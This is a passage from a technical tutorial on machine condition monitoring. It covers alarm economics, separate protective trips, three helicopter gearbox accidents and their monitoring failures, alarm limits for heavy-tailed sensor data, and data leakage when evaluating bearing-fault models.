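It may be acceptable for only one alarm in four to be real if each alarm leads to an hour's check, since the plant would waste only seven hours to catch two failures. If the plant replaces a pump after every alarm, it will replace about seven sound pumps a year, more than the six it now replaces early under its schedule. Staff may also stop taking the alarms seriously.

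If the crew dropped the schedule, the six pumps a year that it now replaces early would, at worst, all run to failure, making 8.4 failures a year. With the same error rates, the monitor would then give about 8.0 true alarms and 7.1 false ones a year. The share of alarms that were real would rise to more than half, but missed failures would also rise, from one every eight years to one every two or three.

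### Which failures the sensors can show

The 95% in this example is an average over all failures, so the monitor could still miss every failure of one type. Engineers usually find such gaps with a failure modes and effects analysis, in which they list each part of the machine, the ways it can fail and what happens when it does. For a monitor, they also ask which reading changes before each failure and how long before.

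The plant must then compare that warning time with its response time. Suppose an engineer reviews the pump alarms only on Mondays and needs a day to confirm one. Up to eight days can pass before the crew stops the pump. Getting a spare takes another two weeks, which affects production but not safety if the pump can stand idle. The warning times below are invented. A real plant would need to get them from its own records, tests or the manufacturer.

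| Failure | Change in vibration | Warning time | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing wears out | Clear | 6 weeks | Monitor |
| Impeller erodes and loses balance | Clear | 3 months | Monitor |
| Shaft cracks | Appears late | 3 days | Scheduled crack test |
| Bearing loses its lubricant | Clear | 5 hours | Automatic temperature trip |
| Seal leaks | None | None | Leak detector and visual checks |

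The monitor can detect a loss of lubricant, but the pump will usually have failed by Monday. Sending alarms straight to a control room with authority to stop the pump would allow staff to act on some of those warnings in time. No change in procedure would help with the seal, because its failure leaves no trace in the vibration readings.

The warning time in such a table should be close to the shortest the plant expects, not the average, because some bearings fail suddenly, as on the PRONOSTIA rig. The table also lets a plant treat each failure separately. For example, the plant could inspect bearings less often while leaving the seal checks and crack tests as they are.

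### Why the trip system should stay separate

A protective trip stops a machine automatically when a reading, such as bearing temperature, passes a fixed limit. Although the monitor already receives similar readings, the trip is still useful, partly because it can stop the machine when the monitor is wrong, switched off or halfway through an update.

Suppose the monitor misses 5% of machine failures and the trip fails to act in 2%. If the two are independent, both will miss 0.1% of failures, or about one every 400 years at 2.4 failures a year. If both depend on one sensor that is out of order 1% of the time, both will miss at least 1% of failures, or about one every 40 years. A shared power supply, network or computer can have the same effect.

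The trip should therefore have its own sensor, wiring and logic, and the monitor should not be able to raise the trip's limit or switch it off. The trip should preferably also measure a different quantity from the monitor, since two vibration sensors will both miss a fault that doesn't cause vibration. A fixed limit is also easy to test by feeding in a known signal, whereas a learned model can change each time someone retrains it.

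A trip, or automatic shutdown, usually happens only once damage is severe, and it requires a machine that can stop safely. A pump often can, but a helicopter can't stop safely in flight, so its crew needs enough warning to land.

### Three helicopter accidents

Helicopters depend on gears, shafts and bearings that often have no backup. Since 1999 the UK has required vibration monitoring on transport helicopters with more than nine passenger seats. Operators do this with a health and usage monitoring system (HUMS). Sensors record vibration during flight, and software turns the recordings into condition indicators, which resemble the health indicators described earlier. Staff then transfer the data to a computer on the ground, which compares some of the indicators with alarm limits.

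#### G-REDL, April 2009

The Super Puma helicopter G-REDL was carrying oil workers to Aberdeen when its main gearbox broke up and its rotor came off, killing all 16 people on board. *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011) traces the accident to a fatigue crack in one of the eight planet gears that circle a central gear in the gearbox's second stage.

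The vibration readings gave no useful warning. Only 18 of the 98 indicators for that part of the gearbox had alarm limits, and none of the bearing indicators did. Configuration errors had also made some bearing indicators invalid. But better limits would probably not have helped, because the remaining data contained no relevant trend. The manufacturer, Eurocopter, later calculated extra indicators from the raw vibration data. Two of these rose in the final weeks, but Eurocopter's specialists said they would not have recommended maintenance based on those increases.

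Monitoring vibration was difficult partly because bearing vibration is weak and fades with distance, and planet-gear bearings move around inside a noisy gearbox. Eurocopter relied mainly on magnetic detectors in the oil to collect metal shed by worn bearings. When the company reviewed cases of surface damage to planet-gear bearings on the same helicopter type, it found that metal debris had revealed every case, and it found no change in vibration in any of them.

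The magnetic detector collected a particle from the failing gear. On 24 March, eight days before the accident, HUMS recorded 667 warnings from the detector, but nobody saw them. The data card had not closed down properly, probably because it was full, so the ground computer displayed no alerts of any kind. The detector and the vibration sensors measured different things, but one fault in the data card could hide the alarms of both.

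The card fault delayed staff by only a day, because they saw new warnings on 25 March and found the particle, which was 2.88 mm long. The engineers had written descriptions but no pictures to identify it by, and they took it for harmless silver or cadmium plating. They consulted Eurocopter by phone and email, but its specialists thought the particles had come from a different part of the gearbox. As a result, nobody opened the planet-gear section to look for more debris, although the manual required it. The operator cancelled a planned gearbox replacement, and the helicopter flew for another 36 hours before the accident.

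Identifying the particle correctly might not have been enough. For a single steel particle of that size, the manual required close monitoring, not grounding the helicopter. The engineers checked the detectors repeatedly over the next 31 flying hours anyway and found nothing. Opening the gearbox might have revealed more particles. People's response was partly at fault, but they had very little evidence to work with. A ring of magnets, meant to keep debris out of the lower gearbox, had also reduced the chance of detecting it.

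The list of failure modes was wrong as well. Eurocopter had assumed that surface damage to the bearing track of a planet gear would not endanger the helicopter. After the accident, it cut up two damaged gears from other helicopters and found cracks growing inward. One of these gears had come out of service in 2005, and a laboratory examination had not found its cracks. Engineers therefore need to correct an analysis of failure modes regularly, using what they find in parts that crews take out of service.

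#### LN-OJF, April 2016

Seven years later, a newer Super Puma, LN-OJF, lost its main rotor near Turøy in Norway, and all 13 people on board died. A planet gear in the second stage of the gearbox had again failed from fatigue. AIN (2016), an aviation news service, reported "clear similarities" with the failed part from G-REDL.

In an early finding, Norway's accident investigators reported that the crack appeared to have grown in a way that neither the mandatory nor the supplementary warning systems were likely to detect (AIBN, *The Helicopter Accident at Turøy*, 2016). If so, the fault lay in the sensing, and neither tighter alarm limits nor more attentive staff would have been a dependable remedy. *Unexpected* (Werfelman, 2018) summarizes the final report as describing an unexpected type of fatigue cracking, so this was another failure that the designers' list had not properly covered.

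#### G-WNSR, December 2016

The third helicopter, a Sikorsky S-92A, lost tail rotor control while landing on a North Sea platform. It spun about 180 degrees and stopped near the edge of the deck, but nobody was hurt. In its *Report on the accident to Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2018), the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) found that a bearing in the tail rotor's control mechanism had failed. The AAIB said that a loss of control earlier in the flight would most likely have sent the helicopter into the sea.

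This time the sensors worked. The evening before, the indicator for bearing vibration had reached just over 17, against an alarm limit of 1.75. But that indicator was in a separate software tool that raised no alerts, so engineers had to look for high values on a chart. The chart covered 82 days, so the last hour's peaks took up less than 0.05% of its width. Two engineers noticed that the scale looked odd and tried to zoom in. Dragging the mouse up and to the right zoomed in on a chart in the main program, but zoomed out in this tool. They decided that the software had a glitch, and one of them meant to mention it to his supervisor but forgot.

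A support team in Norway noticed the high values the next day and phoned Aberdeen more than four hours after the accident. During that morning's first flight, nine of the twelve readings had been over the limit, but the pilots had no display to show them. When they took off again from their first stop, the helicopter swung 45 degrees to the right. They attributed this to the wind and continued.

Even without these mistakes, there was little time to act, because the bearing failed about four flying hours after the indicator first passed its limit. UK guidance allowed up to 25 flying hours between downloads, and the operator's own maximum was five. If the first high reading had come just after a download, the bearing could have failed before the next one. After accidents to two other Super Pumas, whose monitoring had given less than five flying hours' warning, the manufacturer added a cockpit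 indication for the relevant reading.

The designers of HUMS meant it to track gradual wear, not to detect imminent failures, but by 2016, AAIB notes, checking the data was often a necessary step before a helicopter could fly again. The download rules still allowed the data to go unread for longer than a fast failure would take to develop. The investigators recommended analysing the data almost immediately and making any alert available to pilots before take-off and after landing.

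The checks after the accident also showed how few alarms may be genuine. Operators of 253 helicopters reported their results and removed 19 of the shafts that carry these bearings, ten of them because the indicator was over its limit. The manufacturer found unusual wear in only one of the 19, so at least nine of the ten alarms were for bearings without unusual wear. Before the accident, the manufacturer had raised the limit to 2.5 in its newer software because of false alerts, and afterwards it went back to 1.75. The reading on G-WNSR was far above both limits.

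### What the accidents imply for learned monitors

These systems mostly compared one indicator at a time with a limit. A learned monitor can instead detect unusual combinations of indicators, as the pump detector does. In a trial for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, GE Aviation used such a model, trained on data from a helicopter fleet. The company reported that the model was better than the existing limits at highlighting mechanical problems and faulty instruments.

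Jarvis and Sleight had GE Aviation apply the same method to the data from G-REDL. The method detected no anomaly connected with the failed gear, whose readings were well within the fleet's normal range. More training data would not have solved this unless the recordings contained some trace of the crack that was missing from the indicators. The plant in the pump example has the same problem with its seals.

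The G-WNSR case is more encouraging because the helicopter's sensors did pick up the damage. Sikorsky found that changing the alarm limit would not have given earlier warning, but that new algorithms and other indicators would have extended the warning from four flying hours to just over 16. That is enough time for about three downloads at the operator's maximum interval of five hours. However, Sikorsky developed the algorithms after the accident, when it already knew which bearing had failed, so the next failure may not give as much warning.

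The three cases cannot show how often either kind of monitor works, because all three are accidents. When a monitor leads a crew to replace a bad bearing in time, there is no accident to report. Both UK investigations credit HUMS with real benefits.

A learned monitor would still have depended on the data card, the download schedule and the engineers who read the charts. The two engineers at Aberdeen blamed the software even though they had a chart for a particular gearbox. A learned monitor could make their job harder if it combined dozens of readings into one score without showing which part had a problem.

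## Setting alarm limits when sensor readings are not Gaussian

Builders usually set a detector's alarm limit by assuming that healthy readings follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. But machine readings are often heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are far more common than in a Gaussian. A limit meant to give two false alarms a day can then give ten, and raising it removes surprisingly few of them.

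### Where non-Gaussian readings come from

In some machines, the work itself causes impacts. *Assessment of background noise properties in time and time-frequency domains* (Skowronek, Barszcz and colleagues, 2023) lists crushing, cutting, milling, drilling and compression. It describes a copper-ore crusher whose vibration can be nearly Gaussian or full of shocks, depending on the feed, which ranges from sand-like material to rocks weighing a dozen kilograms. Nearby equipment can also add shocks to the signal. A microphone beside a healthy conveyor roller picked up strong impulses from the moving clamp that joins two parts of the belt.

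Measuring equipment also adds extreme readings, because electrical interference and errors in transmitting or processing the data put spikes in the signal. In *Generalized chi-squared detector for LTI systems with non-Gaussian noise*, Hashemi and Ruths (2019) point out that many sensors also respond nonlinearly or round their readings to coarse steps, which changes the shape of the distribution.

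Mixing readings from different operating regimes can give a distribution two peaks. Suppose a pump spends half its time at a low speed, where vibration averages 2 mm/s, and half at a high speed, where it averages 4 mm/s. The standard deviation is 0.2 mm/s at either speed. Over the whole record, the mean is 3 mm/s and the standard deviation is about 1.02 mm/s, so a Gaussian limit of the mean plus three standard deviations is about 6.1 mm/s. At low speed, the vibration could triple without an alarm. Setting a separate limit for each speed would fix this.

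Some quantities, such as vibration strength or a squared distance, cannot fall below zero. Their distributions often have a long upper tail, where the alarm limit is.

Successive readings also tend to be similar, because a pump that vibrates strongly this minute will probably do so the next. This dependence makes false alarms come in bursts, though it does not in itself make readings non-Gaussian. It also makes a day of readings less informative than the same number of independent readings.

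### The usual limits and what they assume

Suppose the plant with 60 pumps starts logging vibration every minute instead of every hour, so each pump produces 1,440 readings a day. The simplest alarm limit is the mean of the healthy readings plus three standard deviations. If healthy readings are Gaussian and the builder knows their true mean and standard deviation, each reading has a 0.00135 probability of exceeding the limit.

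Ksoulos and colleagues used this three-sigma rule in the bearing study described earlier. They calculated a limit for each of the two training bearings from its first 20 recordings, each 1.28 seconds long and taken a minute apart, then applied the higher limit to both. They justify the rule by assuming a Gaussian distribution, but later in the study they describe the healthy state with a mixture of two Gaussians, chosen using a statistical criterion. That fits poorly with a limit derived from one Gaussian, although the second component may only reflect a difference between the two bearings.

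The usual limit for Hotelling's T² assumes that the sensor readings are jointly Gaussian. T² then follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard Gaussian variables, with one degree of freedom for each of the *a* directions that the PCA keeps. For the two-sensor pump, the PCA keeps one direction, so the 99% limit is 6.63, and the morning with a T² of 4.2 would not have caused an alarm. When the healthy record is short, with *n* independent readings, the limit becomes *a*(*n*² − 1)/[*n*(*n* − *a*)] times the matching quantile of the F distribution, which allows for errors in the estimated means and variances.

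Builders often approximate the squared prediction error (SPE) by g times a chi-squared variable with h degrees of freedom. If the healthy SPE has mean m and variance v, then g = v/(2m) and h = 2m²/v. The approximation assumes Gaussian residuals. The pump's healthy SPE has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.02, so g = 0.1, h = 1 and the 99% limit is 0.66. The SPE of 4.5 on the second morning is far above that limit.

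Applying the three-sigma rule directly to SPE would be a mistake even with perfectly Gaussian sensor readings. It gives a limit of 0.52, which 2.2% of healthy readings exceed, causing 32 false alarms a day instead of the expected 1.9. Even a 99% limit allows about 14 false alarms a day on each pump for each distance the plant monitors.

### Why raising the limit barely helps

The expected number of false alarms is the number of healthy readings times the probability that each exceeds the limit. For 1,440 Gaussian readings a day and a three-sigma limit, this is 1,440 × 0.00135, or about 1.9 false alarms a day.

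Now suppose the readings follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a Gaussian near the middle but has much heavier tails. Its variance is 3, so dividing by √3 gives it the same standard deviation as a standard Gaussian. The probability that a reading lies more than k standard deviations above the mean is then

[arctan(1/k) − k/(1 + k²)] / π.

For k = 3, this is (0.3218 − 0.3000)/π, or about 0.0069, which gives 10 false alarms a day. The table shows the same calculation for higher limits.

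| Limit, in standard deviations above the mean | False alarms a day, Gaussian | False alarms a day, Student t |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.0004 | 2.3 |

Raising the limit from three standard deviations to five cuts false alarms by a factor of about 4,700 if the readings are Gaussian, but only by a factor of four if they follow the Student t distribution. The Gaussian tail shrinks roughly as e^(−k²/2), where k is the limit in standard deviations, so each further step removes a larger share of the remaining false alarms. Because the Student t tail shrinks roughly as 1/k³, doubling a high limit removes only seven-eighths of them. With Student t readings, a five-sigma limit would still produce about 140 false alarms a day across all 60 pumps.

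To get one false alarm per pump per month, the plant would need a limit of 4.1 standard deviations if the readings were Gaussian and 21 if they followed a Student t distribution. With the limit at 21, a fault that raised the vibration by ten standard deviations would usually go unnoticed.

Squaring the readings makes the tail heavier. If the probability that a reading exceeds x falls as 1/x³, the probability that its square exceeds x falls only as 1/x^1.5. The squared reading has infinite variance, even though the reading does not. T² and SPE both consist of squares, so if the sensors behave like this Student t, the sample standard deviation of either distance does not converge as the record grows. A limit set at the mean plus three standard deviations would depend mainly on the few largest values in the record.

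### Other ways to set the limit

The most direct alternative is an empirical quantile. The builder sorts the healthy readings and picks a value that only the desired share of them exceeds. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it gives no information about events rarer than those on record. With a thousand readings, the builder cannot tell whether a limit will be exceeded by one reading in 10,000 or one in a million.

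A kernel density estimate smooths the record by replacing each value with a small bump and adding the bumps together. The estimated density at z is

(1/Nh) × Σ ψ((z − zₙ)/h),

where the zₙ are the N healthy values, ψ is the shape of a bump and h is its width. The limit is the point with, say, 99% of the area below it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *An improved mixture of probabilistic PCA for nonlinear data-driven process monitoring*, set limits this way because process variables in real plants hardly ever meet the Gaussian assumption. They used h = 1.06sN^(−1/5), where s is the standard deviation.

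The monitor was tested on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant, after training on 960 normal readings of 33 variables. Separate 99% limits on T² and SPE gave a false-alarm rate of 7.5%, and a single statistic combining the two reduced it to 2.5%. On the 160 normal readings at the start of a test, the separate limits therefore gave 12 false alarms, when about three were expected, and the combined statistic gave 4, when one or two were expected. The combined statistic also missed fewer faulty readings for 16 of the 20 faults, but for three of the faults it still missed more than 80%. The test compared separate and combined statistics, so it does not show how much the kernel limit contributes.

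Kernel estimates are also unreliable far out in the tail. For 1,440 readings with a standard deviation of 1, the bump placed on each reading is about 0.25 wide. If the bumps are Gaussian, the estimated density falls almost to zero within a few widths of the largest reading, so the limit can never be much higher than that reading.

A Gaussian mixture describes the readings as a weighted sum of several bell curves, which suits a machine with several operating regimes. Hashemi and Ruths used mixtures in a detector that compares each measurement with a prediction from known equations, so their method needs more knowledge of the system than a data-driven monitor has. In a simulated example, their formula predicted that 47.8% of healthy readings would exceed the limit, and the simulation gave 48.4%. The ordinary chi-squared formula predicted about 39%. No plant would use a limit that low, and a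 good fit near the middle of a distribution does not guarantee a good fit in the tail. A mixture's tail falls off as fast as that of its widest Gaussian, so it underestimates extremes missing from the training data.

Extreme value theory models only the tail. The builder picks a high threshold u, such as the value that 1% of healthy readings exceed, and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which readings exceed it. This distribution has a scale β and a shape ξ, which is zero for a Gaussian tail and 1/3 for the Student t above. The limit for a false-alarm probability p is

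u + (β/ξ) × [(0.01/p)^ξ − 1].

The formula can extrapolate beyond the largest reading on record, but the resulting limit is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose 30 days of independent pump readings follow the Student t distribution, and 432 of them lie in the top 1%. For one false alarm a month, u = 2.62, β = 0.97 and ξ = 0.33 give a limit of about 22 standard deviations, close to the exact value of 21. But ξ can be estimated from 432 values only to within about 0.06, and an error of that size moves the limit to roughly 18 or 27 standard deviations.

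Robust statistics keep a few extreme readings from distorting the limit, so it varies less from one record to the next. A common method replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with 1.48 times the median distance from the median. For Gaussian data, this gives the same limit as the three-sigma rule. For the Student t, the robust spread is about 0.65 times the true standard deviation, so the limit is lower and produces about 31 false alarms a day instead of 10.

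A better use of the median is to smooth the readings before comparing them with the limit. If the monitor takes the median of every five readings, at least three of the five must exceed the limit to cause an alarm. With independent Student t readings and the ordinary three-sigma limit, this would happen about once every three years. But the plant waits up to five minutes for an alarm and may miss a fault that appears only as brief knocks. If disturbances last several minutes, several readings will be high together and the benefit mostly disappears.

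Alpha-stable models allow for the most extreme readings. Their stability index α can take any value above 0 up to 2. At α = 2 the distribution is Gaussian, and at any lower value its variance is infinite. For α = 1.5, a limit that gives one false alarm a month is about 420 times the distribution's scale parameter, compared with 5.8 times for the Gaussian case. No plausible pump fault would push a reading past the α = 1.5 limit, so fitting such a model to readings that are only moderately heavy-tailed would effectively switch the alarm off.

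### How many normal readings a limit needs

A builder with no model of the distribution's tail might set the alarm limit at the highest reading from a healthy machine. To be 95% confident that this limit keeps the false-alarm probability per reading at or below p, the builder needs about 3/p independent healthy readings. At one reading a minute, allowing one false alarm a day means p = 1/1,440, which requires about 4,300 readings, or three days of data. Allowing one a month requires 90 days.

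Those are minimum figures, because the highest reading may also be far higher than the limit needs to be. If ten healthy readings lie above the limit, the actual false-alarm rate will typically be within about 30% of the intended rate, since the relative error is roughly 1/√10. Collecting those ten takes ten days of independent readings if the intended rate is one false alarm a day, and 300 days if it is one a month.

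Dependence between readings increases these times. If each reading has correlation ρ with the one before, and the correlation decays geometrically, n readings carry about as much information about the mean as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.9, a day's 1,440 readings are equivalent to about 76 independent ones, and the three-day minimum becomes 57 days. The formula is only a rough guide for limits in the tail, where the number of separate episodes of high readings matters most. Ten high readings during the same ten-minute disturbance are closer to one observation than to ten. Pooling readings from the 60 pumps would provide more data, but the common limit would be too high for quiet pumps and too low for noisy ones.

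Small samples raise the false alarm rate even when the readings are Gaussian and independent. If a builder estimates the mean and standard deviation from 20 readings, as in the bearing study, a new healthy reading exceeds the three-sigma limit with an average probability of 0.0043. That is three times the intended rate, or about six false alarms a day at one reading a minute.

Knoth (2021), in *Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior*, studied this problem for a chart that monitors a smoothed estimate of the variance. Each point comes from a group of five readings, and the alarm limit is meant to give an average of 500 groups between false alarms. When the normal variance is estimated from only ten groups, early false alarms become more likely. But there is also about a 10% chance that the chart runs for more than 100,000 groups without a false alarm, because an overestimated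 variance makes the limit too high.

These very long runs make the average misleading. Designers who try to restore the intended average end up lowering the limit. In earlier results that Knoth cites, such a chart took 13 groups on average to detect a 20% rise in the standard deviation if its designers had only ten groups of normal data, and 23 if they knew the normal variance exactly. Detection seemed faster with less data only because the lower limit caused more early false alarms. Knoth instead raises the limit until the chance of a false alarm within a planned period is acceptable, for example 25% within 1,000 groups. A plant manager may also find this probability easier to understand than an average run length.

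### When the noise looks like a damaged bearing

Setting the alarm limit correctly does not help if healthy and faulty machines produce similar readings. Each time a ball rolls over a pit in a bearing ring, it knocks the machine slightly, causing impulses in the vibration that repeat at a regular rate. Engineers look for impulses to detect this damage, but falling rocks and cutting tools can cause them even in a healthy machine.

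Kurtosis, a common measure of impulsiveness, is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for a Gaussian signal. In a set of 1,000 Gaussian readings with a standard deviation of 1, replacing 30 readings with fault impulses of size 3 raises the kurtosis to only about 3.5, but replacing one reading with a random knock of size 20 raises it to about 83.

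Engineers often use kurtosis to choose which frequency band to search for a fault. They compute a spectrogram, which shows how the energy at each frequency changes over time, and calculate the kurtosis of each band. They keep the band with the highest value and check whether its impulses repeat at the rate expected for a bearing defect. Ksoulos and colleagues chose their bands this way, which is reasonable on a laboratory rig that does not crush or cut material. On a crusher, the method may select the band where noise from the rocks is strongest.

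Nowicki, Hebda-Sobkowicz and colleagues (2020), in *Local Defect Detection in Bearings in the Presence of Heavy-Tailed Noise*, compared three replacements for kurtosis:

- The Alpha selector fits an alpha-stable distribution to each band and scores it by 2 − α. It is less sensitive than kurtosis to a few extremes, but it still responds to any impulse, regular or not.
- The conditional-variance selector sorts the values in each band into seven groups, chosen so that all have the same variance if the data are Gaussian. It then compares the middle group with its two neighbours. The most extreme values lie in other groups, so a few huge impulses have little effect.
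- The Spearman selector measures how the bands rise and fall together, using the ranks of the values instead of their sizes. A knock a hundred times larger than the rest counts only as the highest rank, while a regular pattern of smaller impulses still stands out.

The team tried all three selectors on ten seconds of vibration from a copper-ore crusher with a damaged bearing, where the fault and the rocks affected the same frequencies. The Alpha selector kept much of the noise between 5 and 11 kHz and left random impulses of up to 2.5 units. The conditional-variance selector reduced the random impulses to 1.6 units and the rest of the background to about a third of its original level. The Spearman selector picked out the fault's band most clearly, but overall it performed about as well as the conditional-variance selector. Neither of these two removed the random impulses completely, because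 no frequency filter can separate two signals that share a band.

Nowicki and colleagues then simulated 1,000 signals for each combination of noise strength and fault frequency, with fault impulses of size 3. The Spearman selector worked well at any degree of overlap when the random impulses were no larger than about 18. With larger random impulses, it performed worse as the overlap grew, and the conditional-variance selector did slightly better when the overlap was complete. Their score for comparing the methods requires knowing how often the fault's impulses repeat. Engineers can calculate this for a known bearing defect, but they cannot use the score to look for a fault that nobody expected.

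### Testing for infinite variance

Kurtosis, autocorrelation and the ordinary power spectrum all require a finite variance. A real sensor has a limited range, so the variance of its readings is always finite. But if the sample variance keeps jumping as new extremes arrive, a model with infinite variance describes the readings better.

Skowronek and colleagues propose checking whether the fourth moment is finite by tracking the running average of the fourth power of the readings. The average settles to a constant if the moment is finite, and otherwise keeps making large jumps. They apply the check to each frequency band of the spectrogram, because squaring can turn a signal with finite variance into one with infinite variance. This happens to Student t noise with more than two but no more than four degrees of freedom.

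The check was applied to four recordings from healthy machines. The vibration of a conveyor pulley's bearings passed, while the sound recorded beside the conveyor roller did not. The crusher's readings failed at one load and passed at another, so a plant cannot assume that one test result will hold when the load changes.

In *Testing for finite variance with applications to vibration signals from rotating machines*, Skowronek, Zimroz and Wyłomańska (2024) turn this idea into a formal test with a nominal error rate of 5%. They tried several versions on simulated data. The table shows how often two of them indicated infinite variance in samples of 1,000 independent readings. One uses the average second power of the readings and the other uses the average fourth power.

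| Simulated readings | True variance | Second-power test | Fourth-power test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Finite | 5% | 5% |
| Mixture of two Gaussians, 90% from the narrower | Finite | 5% | 95% |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | Finite | 18% | 95% |
| Student t, 1.5 degrees of freedom | Infinite | 53% | 95% |
| Alpha-stable, α = 1.9 | Infinite | 19% | 94% |

The fourth-power test rejects almost any distribution that is not Gaussian, so a rejection is weak evidence of infinite variance. The second-power test gives fewer false positives but misses about half of the cases with 1.5 degrees of freedom. It also gives nearly the same result for the Student t with three degrees of freedom as for the alpha-stable distribution, although only the latter has infinite variance. A builder could not use either test to choose between those two models, which lead to very different alarm limits.

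On real data, none of the versions of the test rejected finite variance for two one-second segments from the conveyor bearing. For 102 seconds of crusher vibration, the versions that use fourth or higher powers rejected it, and those that use second powers did so in most segments. The crusher readings are clearly not Gaussian, but the simulations leave some doubt about whether infinite variance is the right description. Skowronek and colleagues designed the main version of the test for independent readings, so in the spectrogram analysis they avoided overlapping time windows and kept only frequency bands with little correlation over time.

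### Heavy tails in remaining-life predictions

Extreme readings can also distort predictions of remaining useful life (RUL). In the earlier pump example, the health indicator is at 4 and drifts upward by 0.02 a day, and the pump fails when it reaches 10, so the expected remaining life is 300 days. Suppose the monitor estimates the current level by averaging ten readings, nine of which are 4 and one of which is 24 because something struck the pump. The average is 6, which cuts the predicted life to 200 days. The median is still 4, but it would respond more slowly than the average to a real jump in damage.

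A Wiener model, which adds Gaussian steps to a steady drift, is also vulnerable to brief spikes in the data. If a builder estimates the size of the steps from 100 days of data, a one-day spike of 2 units roughly triples the estimate, from 0.1 to 0.3. The standard deviation of the predicted life then rises from 87 days to about 260, although the pump has not changed.

Neural networks have a similar weakness when trained to minimize squared error, because one error of 10 days adds as much to the total as a hundred errors of 1 day. Builders can instead use the absolute error or the Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows only linearly for large ones. Minimizing the absolute error trains the network to predict the median remaining life, which may differ from the mean. With either loss, a spike in the sensor data can still distort a prediction in service, so the monitor needs to filter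 or clip its inputs.

Noise in a health indicator also changes as a machine wears. Kuzio, Zimroz and Wyłomańska (2025), in *A procedure for assessing of machine health index data prediction quality*, describe a common three-stage pattern. While the machine is healthy, the indicator is almost flat and its spread grows only slightly. In the warning stage, both the level and the spread rise linearly. In the critical stage, both rise along a curve, sometimes with impulsive disturbances. A model with constant Gaussian noise will therefore tend to underestimate the uncertainty near failure, when few readings are left to correct it.

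A gamma process or an inverse Gaussian process can replace the Wiener process. Both allow only positive steps, so damage can only accumulate. With the pump's drift and step size, the Wiener model lets the indicator fall on 42% of days. In a gamma process with the same daily mean and variance, wear comes mostly in occasional jumps of around half a unit. The inverse Gaussian process has a different skewed distribution of step sizes, but the variance is finite in both. A noisy indicator does go down at times, so with either process the builder has to model measurement noise separately.

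Lévy-stable processes allow much larger jumps than Wiener processes because their steps follow an alpha-stable distribution, so long forecasts are very uncertain. Over 300 days, the spread of a Wiener forecast grows to about 17 times its one-day value, while the spread of a Lévy-stable forecast with α = 1.5 grows to about 45 times. If the jumps come from passing knocks rather than wear, they are still modelled as permanent damage, and the predicted range for the pump's remaining life is far too wide.

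Kuzio and colleagues test whether a model suits the data by using it to simulate many future paths of the indicator. They accept the forecast if at least a chosen share of the simulated paths are as far from the typical path as the actual record is, or further. One of their measures of distance is the mean squared error, which a single impulse can dominate. Another counts how many of the indicator's steps exceed a quantile that the model predicts, so an impulse of any size adds at most one.

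## Splitting the data and choosing the score so that the test is honest

Builders test a model by setting aside part of the recorded data, training on the rest, and comparing its output with what happened in the part they set aside. The result depends heavily on how they divide the data. Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, trained the same network on the same bearing recordings and measured 99.9% accuracy with one split and 30% with another.

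### Making the test copy the use

Test data should differ from the training data in the same ways that data from the monitor's future use will. If the monitor will be used on new machines, no machine may appear in both the training and the test data. The invented plant replaces each failed pump with a new one, so an RUL predictor trained on the 12 failed pumps will only be used on other pumps, and its builder has to hold out whole pumps for the test. A detector that learns each pump's normal readings from the pump's first weeks will later monitor the same pump, so its builder should train on the early weeks and test on later ones. If the plant also plans to run at new speeds, the builder has to hold out speeds too.

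Data leakage occurs when a test gives the model information it would not have in use, which makes the score too good. In machine monitoring, this usually happens because the training and test data have too much in common.

| Leak | What the training and test data share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Segment | One continuous recording | The first 8 seconds of a recording in training, the last 2 in the test |
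| Repetition | The machine and its operating conditions | Two recordings of pump 7 at 1,500 rpm |
| Operating condition | The machine, at a different load or speed | Pump 7 at 1,500 rpm in training, at 1,800 rpm in the test |
| Machine | The machine, whatever else differs | Pump 7 with slight wear in training, with heavy wear in the test |

Splitting by machine prevents all four.

Overlapping windows make segment leakage worse. In the pump example, a new one-week window starts every 24 hours, so neighbouring windows share six of their seven days and their labels differ by only 24 hours. If the builder puts a random fifth of the windows in the test set, about 96% of the test windows will have an immediate neighbour in the training set. A program that copied the label of the most similar training window would be off by only about a day in this test, on lives of up to 20,000 hours, but would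 be useless on a new pump.

Shamim and colleagues got their 99.9% accuracy this way. They cut a single run of a bearing test rig into windows that overlapped in all but one time step, then split the windows at random between training and test data. When they divided the run into 44 separate chunks and kept each chunk whole, accuracy fell to 30%. Always answering "healthy" would have scored about 50%, so the network had learned nothing useful. Even the stricter split does not test the model on new machines. When the team applied it to the simulated C-MAPSS engines, the training and test data could contain different parts of the same engine's life.

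When a plant has not recorded which bearing was installed where, Vieira and colleagues suggest splitting the data by sensor and keeping nearby sensors together, because each one also picks up its neighbours' vibration. Both sensors on a pump would therefore stay on the same side of the split.

### One trained model, several test sets

Scores fall when researchers split the data by bearing, but the reason is not always clear. Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024), in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*, cite two earlier examples from the CWRU recordings. Hendriks and colleagues saw accuracy drop from 95% to 53%, and Abburi and colleagues saw it drop from 85.8% to 69.5%. Holding out bearings also leaves fewer to train on, so the models may have done worse because they learned from less varied data.

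Vieira and colleagues removed this doubt by testing the same trained model on two sets of recordings. One set contained recordings from bearings used in training, and the other contained only recordings from bearings that were not.

They first tried the idea on simulated data, for which they could calculate the best possible score. The data had 40 samples from each of 48 bearings, half of them faulty. Three features gave weak evidence of a fault, averaging 1.5 in faulty bearings and 0 in healthy ones, with noise of standard deviation 1. Another 48 features each identified a single bearing, averaging 8 for that bearing whether or not it was faulty. The best possible rule averages the three fault features and calls the bearing faulty if the result exceeds 0.75. That average has a standard deviation of 1/√3, so the rule is right with probability Φ(0.75√3), or 90.3%, where Φ is the cumulative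 Gaussian distribution.

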